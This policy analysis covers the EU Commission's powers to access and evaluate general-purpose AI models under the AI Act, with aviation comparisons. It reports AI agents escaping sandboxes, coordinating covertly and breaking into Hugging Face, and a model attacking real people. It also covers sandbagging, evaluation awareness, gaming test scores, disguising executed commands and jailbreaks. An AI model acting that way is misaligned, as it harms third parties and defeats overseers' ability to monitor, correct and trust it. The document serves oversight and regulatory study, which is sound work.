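Article 92(3) of the AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose AI model through an application programming interface (API), which other software uses to send the model requests and receive its answers. The Commission can also request access through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Its implementing regulation of July 2026 lists what those means can be. The Commission has so far only sent requests for information, so the rules on access are largely untried.

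### From an API to an employee's access

The access the Commission requests must suit the evaluation's objectives, and the provider may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

| Access | What evaluators can do | What they can find |
|---|---|---|
| API | Send requests and read the answers | How the product responds, and which requests it refuses |
| Internal access | Use versions and tools that the company keeps for its staff | What the model does without its usual safeguards |
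| Source code | Read the programs that run the model and its filters | Whether a filter covers every route to the model |
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Run, compare and retrain copies of the model | Abilities that training has suppressed, and differences between versions |
| Hosting infrastructure | Examine the computers and settings that run the model | Which version users get, which safeguards are on and what logs exist |
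| System state | Read and change the model's internal signals while it works | Signs of a plan or suspicion that the model does not write down |

That row gives the most natural reading of "internal access", which the regulation does not define. The term may also cover every level of access that the provider's employees have. The broader reading matters because developers often keep a version of the model that they have not trained to refuse harmful requests. Evaluators can use that version to measure what the model could do for someone who got past every safeguard.

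An evaluator can use an API to test how a product treats its users, but the results can be misleading about the underlying model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two products are the same model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when Fable's filters block a request, a different model answers it. An evaluator who sends Fable 5.2 a dangerous biology question may therefore be testing Claude Opus 5 instead.

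In early testing, Anthropic also recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor, and it says the safeguards are equally robust. Evaluators could use the API to check that the new filter still blocks the dangerous requests they know about. To learn which requests the old filter blocked and the new one allows, they would need access to both filters or to the company's logs.

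Source code can reveal a gap that no test of the API would find. For example, a company might apply its filter to the API and the website but forget a coding tool that reaches the model by another route.

Evaluators who have the weights can retrain the model. Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) found that the best such methods could be undone within 16 steps of further training. An evaluator who only asked the model questions might conclude that the knowledge was gone. This matters most if someone could steal the weights or if the company plans to publish them.

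Access to the hosting infrastructure lets inspectors see what happened on the company's own machines. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It found a fourth only while assembling transcripts for METR, and then widened the search to about 481 million. The models had reached the internet because of a misconfiguration, which an inspector could have noticed beforehand by examining the test machines, but not by questioning the models through an API.

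The system state includes the signals inside a model as it processes a request. *Everything You Need to Know About Claude Mythos*, the software company Vellum's account of tests on an earlier Claude model, describes how the model reasoned internally about gaming a test's scoring while writing something else in its reasoning. Anthropic detected this only by reading the internal signals. But these signals are still hard to interpret, so such a reading is better used as a reason to investigate than as proof.

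### What API testers miss

Two experiments from 2025 compared ways of auditing a model whose secret the organisers knew. In one, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query it through an API, failed.

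Four teams are a small sample, and because the fourth lacked both the weights and the training data, the results don't show how much each contributed to the other teams' success. This matters in the EU because the implementing regulation does not mention training data in its list of types of access. The list is not exhaustive, and the AI Office could also request information about the data under Article 91, but an evaluator who received only the weights would have less than the successful teams had.

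The second experiment concerned sandbagging, which is when a model performs below its real ability in a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release, published the results in December 2025. One team trained some models to underperform, and another tried to identify them with ten methods. Methods that relied on questions and answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Reading internal signals was more promising but unreliable. Training the model on a single correct example was the most effective way to recover the hidden ability, but evaluators cannot do this through an ordinary API. The training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging.

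Deeper access is therefore most useful for finding out what a model can do or what may be hidden in it. For a simple question, such as whether a chatbot refuses a certain type of request, testing through an API is quicker and exposes fewer secrets.

### Keeping the tests from the provider

The Commission may require a provider to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's access, as far as this is needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise the provider could read the evaluators' questions and block them before the tests ended. Companies have cheated on regulators' tests before. In 2015 US officials announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut emissions only during the test.

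Companies use logs to notice intruders, so switching them off creates a security risk. If someone stole an evaluator's password, the provider might not notice the thief. Because the condition is that logging stops only as far as necessary, the provider could keep an alarm that records any attempt to copy the weights, without recording the evaluator's questions.

The AI Office would have to keep its own full record of the tests, since it may need to prove a breach. If it moves towards a fine, the provider receives the documents on which the preliminary findings are based and has at least 21 days to reply. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file, on terms that bar them from passing it on to the provider.

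The regulation also covers information that providers share through an API in real time or near real time. The Commission sets the method and duration, and may first invite the provider to suggest alternatives. This access could let officials observe a model in operation for several weeks, which would be closer to an en-route inspection than anything else in the rules on models. But the clause only governs how the information is shared, so the Commission would need to use another power to demand it.

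### Who does the testing

Article 92 gives the task to the AI Office, and the Commission may also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

| Evaluator | How the Commission chooses |
|---|---|
| AI Office staff | No special procedure |
| Member of the scientific panel | Direct appointment |
| Other independent expert | A call for expressions of interest, which can produce a standing list |
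| Contractor | The EU's ordinary procurement rules |

Appointed experts need relevant expertise and must be independent of every provider of AI models or systems throughout their appointment. The Commission considers whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It also considers any contracts the expert had with the provider or its competitors over at least the 12 months before the evaluation. Each expert declares their interests.

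The rule on contracts could exclude some of the best candidates, because much of the practical experience of testing advanced models comes from working with their developers. Apollo Research, for example, specialises in detecting deception by AI models and has begun a pilot with OpenAI. The regulation requires the Commission to consider such relationships but does not automatically disqualify experts who have them. The Commission will probably sometimes have to choose between an evaluator who knows a developer's systems well and one without ties that could suggest bias.

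The Commission must also consider an expert's earlier appointments to evaluate models for it. The regulation gives no reason, but an expert who depends on the Commission for repeat work might hesitate to report that the Commission's suspicions were unfounded.

Providers may object to an expert by filing a reasoned submission. The Commission may end the appointment if the submission "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria. This high standard prevents a company from delaying an evaluation by casting doubt on one expert after another, but a reasonable doubt may not be enough to remove an expert.

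### Trade secrets and stolen weights

Providers worry that an evaluator might learn how they build their models and pass it on, deliberately or not, to a competitor. They also worry that someone might steal the weights from the evaluator, whose computers may be less secure than the provider's.

The independence rules partly address the first worry. To address the second, the Commission must assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing them, and may end the appointment if the expert fails to protect confidential information. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, officials may request only strictly necessary data, and must protect it and delete it once they no longer need it. The implementing regulation applies the same duties to the experts.

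The regulation allows evaluators to access the model's weights but neither requires nor forbids copying them outside the company. Evaluators could often run the same tests on the provider's machines with logging off. This would be safer for most tests because the weights would stay where they are, but the provider would control the equipment, and evaluators would need a way to check that it ran the right model. If a leak were the Commission's fault, the company could claim damages from the EU, but this would not make the weights secret again.

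Evaluators can also lose control of the model they are testing. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the incident for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. A provider could reasonably ask the AI Office how it would prevent a similar incident.

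After the Commission published a draft of the regulation in March 2026, AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, criticised its reference to "all levels of access granted to employees" because the standard would differ from one provider to the next. It proposed access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives" instead (PPC Land, 2026). The final text keeps the reference to employees, but it answers most of the objection by requiring the access to be appropriate to the objectives and obliging providers to open only the elements necessary for them. A company that lets hundreds of employees use a version without safeguards would also struggle to justify refusing it to a few officials.

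AI & Partners also objected that a provider could not contest the terms of access before it had to comply. The final regulation adds no special procedure for this. A provider can ask the EU's courts to annul the decision and to suspend it in the meantime, but must comply unless the courts suspend it. By contrast, Uuk (2026) welcomed the draft for the legal certainty it provided and made seven recommendations to strengthen it, in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute.

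Readers can compare the two versions using the accounts of the draft in PPC Land and in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logging of the evaluators' access | The provider may have to "disable and remove" it | The provider may have to disable it |
| Timing of access | "Timely and effective" | Without undue delay and within the deadline in the decision |
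| Experts' contracts | With the provider, over the previous 12 months | With that provider or any other, over at least the previous 12 months |
| Choice of experts | An open and transparent procedure, with exceptions | A call for expressions of interest, possibly a standing list, with the same exceptions |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |

The final text also lets the Commission set minimum standards for performance, latency (the delay before an answer) and throughput (how many requests the model handles in a given time). Neither account of the draft mentions these standards. Without them, a provider could comply with an access request and still make a proper test impossible.

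### Three thousand attempts

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts. They send harmful requests and count how often the model gives real help.

If the failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, each attempt would have a 99.9% chance of ending safely. The chance of 3,000 safe results in a row would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. If the rate were higher, the chance would be smaller. Evaluators who see no failure in 3,000 independent attempts can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If they see even one failure, they need more attempts to reach the same conclusion.

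| Failure rate to rule out | Attempts needed with no failure | Attempts needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

Whether this testing is practical depends on how quickly evaluators can run their attempts. If each attempt is a ten-minute conversation, running 3,000 of them one after another takes 500 hours, or almost three weeks. If the provider lets evaluators run 50 at once, it takes ten hours.

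The attempts also have to be independent. Evaluators might write 100 harmful requests and send each one 30 times. In the worst case, each wording either always gets past the safeguards or never does, so the 3,000 attempts count as only 100. If none got through, the evaluators could then rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

Even a sound result applies only to the kind of request that the evaluators sent. Attackers keep trying requests until something works, then reuse and share it. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's testers found a way to bypass the safeguards of every system they tested. The time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. Evaluators should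 therefore report how long skilled attackers needed as well as how often ordinary requests failed.

### Models that recognise a test

The calculation assumes that a model behaves the same in a test as in ordinary use. But models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

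If the same share applied to the 3,000 attempts above, the model would have raised the possibility of a test in all but 120 of them. An evaluator who trusted only those 120 could rule out only failure rates above about 2.5%, or 1 in 40, even if all of them were safe. This is a pessimistic reading, because a model that suspects a test may still behave normally. The problem affects the model's own refusals far more than a separate filter, which only classifies each request.

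In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

Evaluators often check the reasoning that a model writes before it answers for signs that it suspects a test, but this is becoming less reliable. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Such a model could also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that many of the properties that allow models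 to be monitored are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Anthropic's November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document that describes its tests of the model, also reports an automated audit in which one AI system examined the model's internal signals and another scored them. In 43% of the transcripts, the scorer judged that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the system card barely estimates how the behaviour changed, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell how far to discount the good results.

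A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without an opening line saying that the environment measured their behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. The rate for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a couple of days on the work, calls it very tentative, and tested only one change to the instructions, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

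If models behave better when they suspect a test, the evidence that newer models are safer is harder to interpret. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, in 39% of scenarios. The figure for Mythos 5.2 was 3.1%, according to Pogorelec. Training may well have improved the model, but Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic and AISI had already disagreed in October about whether better training or evaluation awareness explained the better behavior of models newer than Mythos 5, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

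Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. When Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. As with pilots under observation, evaluators learn more from a failure than from a success.

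Access to the system state offers a partial remedy. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic has studied how models behave when it suppresses the internal signals associated with recognising a test. The right to "inspect and modify" the system state would let the Commission's evaluators do the same. They could run the 3,000 attempts twice, once normally and once with those signals suppressed, and compare the failures. A large difference would be a warning that the model may behave differently when it recognises a test, but a small one would be reassuring only if the evaluators had found the right signals, which they could not be sure of.

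### What no number of queries can show

At the invented AI developer, staff tested version 14 of the model, engineers started using version 17 on 9 March, and the officer signed on 16 March. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that engineers used version 17 before the officer signed, and the AI Office then evaluates that version.

The model's answers depend on its weights, its settings and the request. The signature changes none of these, so each answer is just as likely whether the officer signed before or after the first use. After 3,000 answers, or 3 million, the official should still put the chance at 30%. The model might mention a date if the company had trained it on internal documents, but that date would be unreliable, and the official could request the record directly.

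Testing can reveal a different problem in the same file. Suppose the company's results for version 14 show 2 failures in 4,000 attempts. The evaluators run the same test on version 17 and get 12 failures in 3,000. If version 17 were as safe as the file implies, they would expect one or two failures, and the chance of 12 or more would be less than one in a million. Either the retraining weakened the safeguards or the company's staff scored the test more leniently. If the evaluators have the weights of both versions, they can confirm that the versions differ.

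Access to the hosting infrastructure would help the evaluators narrow down the date. If the company still has its usage logs, they could find that the first request to version 17 came on 9 March. But the officer's approval is probably in separate software for managing decisions, and Article 92 gives access to the model, not everything that employees can open. The AI Office would still have to use Article 91 to request the time of the signature.

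Some developers are starting to let outsiders look at such procedures directly. In an embedded evaluation, independent evaluators work inside the company and test its safety claims, for example that its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) sets out how this could work, building on Apollo Research's pilot with OpenAI. An evaluator working at the invented developer might hear on 10 March that engineers were already using version 17, and could ask the officer about it the same day. The company would have to invite the evaluator, and could choose which claims the evaluator tests.

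## Companies abroad and models not yet released

An evaluator who works inside an AI developer has to be where the engineers are, which for most leading developers is outside the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. The engineers may also be working with a model that the company has not released and may never release. Aviation authorities have settled rules on how far they may oversee a foreign airline and how early their oversight of an aircraft begins, but much of this is still undecided for AI developers.

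### Inspecting foreign airlines and repair stations

Article 16 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, allows each member country to search other members' aircraft when they land or depart, and to inspect their certificates and other required documents, without unreasonable delay. Almost every country has joined, so an airline cannot avoid inspection by basing itself in a lenient country.

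Article 16 covers the aircraft and its papers but not the airline's offices. To see more, authorities make access a condition of doing business. Under a 2014 EU regulation, non-EU airlines need a safety authorisation from EASA to fly commercially in the EU. An airline that holds one must give EASA access to its facilities and operational documents, wherever they are.

More than 900 repair stations outside the United States hold an FAA certificate to work on US aircraft, and each must allow the FAA to inspect it at any time. US law requires the FAA to inspect them every year and, since 2024, to do so without notice, as far as international agreements and local law permit. In much of the EU, national authorities carry out these inspections for the FAA under an agreement with the United States, and the FAA checks samples of their work.

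Inspectors can rarely make surprise visits abroad if they need a visa or have to tell the host country's authority.

### What reaches a developer outside the EU

Article 2 of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text, covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even if the provider is established outside the EU. Most of the AI Office's powers therefore apply to a company in San Francisco, with the main exception of the power to enter its premises.

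| Power | Does it reach a company outside the EU? | Through whom |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information about a model | Yes | The company or its authorised representative in the EU |
| Access to a model | Yes, over a remote connection | The company's engineers, who open the access |
| Request for information about an AI system | Yes | The company, with a copy to a national authority |
| Remote inspection of an AI system | Probably | Staff who can open the relevant records |
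| Entry to premises | No | Only an office in the EU, and only for AI systems |
| Order to restrict or withdraw a model | Yes, for the EU market | The company |
| Fine | Yes | The company, though collecting it is easier if it has assets in the EU |

Under Article 54 of the Act, a provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a model on the market. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and gives the AI Office information on request. The Office may write to the representative instead of the provider. If the representative thinks the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. A conscientious representative could therefore be a useful source, but it will usually have the documents the company gave it, not the usage logs. Providers of free, open-source models need no representative unless the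 model has systemic risk.

For AI systems, ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* states that a copy of each formal request goes to the national authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is located. The article does not explain how a remote inspection works, or what officials can do if staff abroad decline to join a call.

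A developer could limit what officials find at its EU office by giving staff there access to very little data, and it would have ordinary security reasons for doing so.

EASA can visit a foreign airline's headquarters because the airline agreed to this in return for access to the European market. The EU could have asked the same of AI developers that sell models in Europe, since they also depend on that access. The AI Act instead relies on the threat of losing it. This gives developers a strong incentive to answer written requests, but it does not let officials inspect their offices, and it has no effect on companies that do not sell in the EU.

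### When oversight of an aircraft begins

Aviation authorities oversee an airline's training, rest periods and maintenance long before a flight, and they also oversee aircraft that no airline has bought. A US manufacturer needs an experimental certificate from the FAA before it flies a prototype, and the FAA attaches conditions, which typically limit where the aircraft may fly. Test flights must take place over open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic. While the manufacturer seeks approval for the design, it must also let the FAA carry out any inspection or test needed to check compliance. In the EU, a prototype normally flies under a permit to fly.

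A manufacturer can run an engine on a test stand without such a certificate, but it needs one for the first flight, when a failure could harm people who have nothing to do with the company. This applies even if nobody has sold or advertised the aircraft.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers a model that is still in internal testing. On the narrow reading, a provider has no duties for a model that stays in the laboratory. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A company that only tests a model does not supply it to anyone. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before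 a model reaches the market.

In a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, Zhang Ying concludes that these definitions together exclude the unreleased model involved in the July break-in at Hugging Face, but acknowledges real room for other interpretations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers raised the same objection after the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

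The broad reading relies on other parts of the Act. Under Article 55, providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their most capable models. Some development risks arise before release, so a duty that began only at release would come too late to address them. A defender of the narrow reading can answer that Article 55 applies only to models that already meet the definition, and that "development" refers to later work on those models.

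Recital 97 exempts a company that uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that the Act can cover internal use that affects other people. But recitals have less legal force than articles, so a court might not accept this argument on its own.

Pistillo (2025) examines these provisions and several others in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* and calls the question open. Pistillo also considers the exemption in Article 2(6) for models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. That exemption is hard to apply to a model that also writes the company's commercial software. Internal use can also last for months. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release.

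The European Commission's guidelines for model providers (2025) treat a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training, and count the provider's later work on it, before or after release, as part of the same model. On this view, an unreleased version that comes from the same pre-training run as a released one is the same model, which is already on the market. Whether two versions share a run is a question of fact rather than definition, and the AI Office could settle it with one question in a letter to the provider.

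Article 2(8) also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from its exemption. This is probably the weakest argument for the broad reading. An agent that breaks into another company's servers is acting in the real world, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which implies that somebody planned it.

The narrow reading fits the wording better for a model that customers will never use and that shares no pre-training run with a released model. It fits much less well when staff rely on the model for months, or when the model is a newer version of one already on sale. At the invented AI developer, engineers used version 17 for a week before the officer signed. If the company was already selling an earlier version, the Act probably covers that week of use. If the model was entirely new, the company could argue that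 it had no legal duty yet, although signatories of the Code of Practice have promised to apply their frameworks to internal use too.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access and was not supposed to communicate with the others. The agents had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products so that the company could measure what they could do. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible.

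The agents could install software through a shared server, which they discovered they could also use to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets.

Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model. The agents using Sol played a smaller part, but they copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

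METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how OpenAI scored the test. They were trying to get round a check they had read about online, but OpenAI's version of the scoring did not include it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
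|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message for others on the shared server |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet through the server |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 4 to 8 July | The agents' activity crashes the server; OpenAI's staff block one route, rebuild the server and resume testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
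| 11 to 12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it |
| 19 to 20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity and then to the link with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

The people who led the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating, although a team had seen some of this in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. The rule that agents work in isolation was sound in design, but by late May some OpenAI staff had evidence that it was not working.

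### How the AI Office learned of it

Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the incidents. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official as saying that both providers informed the Commission before they told the public. But according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

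Both accounts could be nearly true. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and published the news the next day, so any warning about its own role probably came at most about a day before publication. The official spoke for the Commission, while Benifei may have meant the EU's institutions more generally. On either account, the AI Office depended on OpenAI to tell it.

Lawyers also differ on whether OpenAI had to tell anyone. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the episode shows the need for better rules on sharing information. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI did have to report this incident under the AI Act, but that future incidents may escape the duty. A likely reason is that a released model took part in this one. If only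 the internal research model had been involved, the duty would have depended on the broad reading of the Act.

The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to send a first report after they learn that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI would have had until about 25 July, so a private message to the AI Office on 20 or 21 July would have met the deadline.

In a later, less clear case, OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had also used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but the Commission would not say when, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box".

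### From talks to formal requests

On 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time" for these providers to get their models under control, and pointed out that the Commission could restrict or even recall a model. By then the Commission had not said whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received its August letters. Huxiu listed both as recipients, but both had regular informal contact with the AI Office, and the letters had gone mainly to companies without it.

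Formal requests about the summer's incidents followed in October. Constantin reports that on 9 October Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the AI Office's first requests covered three topics, including security and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The AI Office is right to ask about containment, but OpenAI's sandbox was also supposed to be closed in July, and an official who asks in general terms will probably receive only a description of the sandbox.

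By 6 December the Commission had announced no formal proceedings, evaluation of a model under Article 92, corrective measure or fine in either case, though several headlines called its requests an investigation. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September and was testing both, according to Cornelißen, but it does not enforce the AI Act.

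Proceedings may still follow. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That theory fits the word "development" in Article 55, but the companies would probably argue that the exemption for testing applies. Opening proceedings would be a step toward a fine, but it would not give the AI Office any new access.

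### What METR could see as a guest

After promising a review with outside advisers (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI invited METR to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models.

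The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions in advance, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together and whether the test itself contributed.

| Subject | What METR had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files | Direct access to OpenAI's systems |
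| Staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers | Any right to require an answer |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, without its cybersecurity filters | The internal model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted |
| Period | Mostly 7 to 13 July | The earlier incidents in training and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network |
| Causes and remedies | The agents' stated reasons | How training produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI's fixes would help |
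| Publication | Its own report | The last word on which non-public details to include |

Fortune (2026) drew attention to the narrow range of dates. METR says its formal scope began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts it read came from 7 July or later. Both dates exclude late May, so METR could not examine why the team's observations had not reached the people in charge.

The first visit also shows how much an inspector's findings can depend on who selects the records. OpenAI initially provided about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps in its draft reports, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts using a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. METR revised its findings considerably, and it estimates that its final dataset covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI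 deserves credit for agreeing to provide more transcripts, but it could have refused.

The records had other weaknesses. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command from the one it ran. METR found only small experiments of this kind. The transcripts were also so long that METR had to use AI agents to read most of them, and those agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes noticed only later.

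OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR's confidential version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one, so METR paraphrased others. METR says it noted in the report any other removal that was important to its conclusions. It also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions on wording and redaction, though it stands by its findings. An authority that can insist on access has less reason for this worry.

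According to The Decoder, METR had already said that a fuller inquiry would involve tracing the behaviour to particular training runs and checking whether the developer's remedies would deal with the causes. METR thought this could take weeks or months.

### What each power could have found before the break-in

The AI Office had no enforcement powers until August. To compare the powers themselves, suppose that it had held them since May.

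Between late May and 7 July, the documents a signatory sends without being asked would have revealed little about tests of an unreleased model.

A request for information could have revealed more, depending on its wording. If officials had asked how OpenAI isolated agents under test, a truthful reply would have described the sandbox. If they had asked whether any agent had ever escaped, the reply would have depended on whether the person drafting it had heard from the right team. The leaders of the July response had not, and a company lawyer would probably not have known more. The most useful request would have been for the server's own logs of every internet connection that test agents had made since 1 May. To ask for this, officials would have needed to know that all the agents shared a server.

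An evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol might have shown its tendency to cheat on impossible tasks. METR's counts suggest that testing Sol alone would have been a poor substitute for testing the internal model, since only 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the larger set came from Sol. The AI Office could have requested access to the internal model only on the broad reading of the Act. Even with access, it would have needed to run many agents on a shared server to see them cooperate. Evaluators who tested one agent at a time in their own secure environment would have missed the cooperation.

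An inspection under Article 75a would have found nothing, because the tests did not concern a chatbot on the market and OpenAI's main research offices are not in the EU. The AI Office's best chance of finding out was the whistleblower tool. Someone on the team that noticed the forbidden internet access could have reported it within days.

An inspector with the same rights at OpenAI as at an airline could enter without grounds for suspicion, read the plan that requires agents to work in isolation, and ask the people running the tests whether an agent had ever escaped it. At least one team could have said yes. After 4 July, the inspector could also have asked what had crashed a server that many tests depended on.

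An inspector who visited on one random day a year would have had a 12% chance of arriving in the 43 days from 26 May to 7 July. With four random visits a year, the chance of at least one falling in that period would have been about 39% (1 − (322/365)^4). OpenAI's own security staff examined the server in early July and did not realise what the message board meant, so an inspector with less technical knowledge might easily have missed it too, even if they had visited during those days.

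Two other aviation rules might have mattered more than a visit. EU Regulation No 376/2014 requires airlines to report certain safety occurrences, including many that harmed nobody, to their authority within 72 hours of learning of them. Under an equivalent rule for AI developers, the AI Office would have learned of the events of late May about six weeks before the attack, provided the team had recognised what it was seeing. The Code of Practice requires reports only of serious incidents, so a company generally need not report a near miss.

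An experimental certificate would also have let an authority set conditions in advance, such as separate servers for each agent or no path to the internet. Officials might not have chosen the right conditions, because in May few people outside the laboratories had reason to think that hundreds of agents might organise themselves through a server for installing software.

### What each power could have found afterwards

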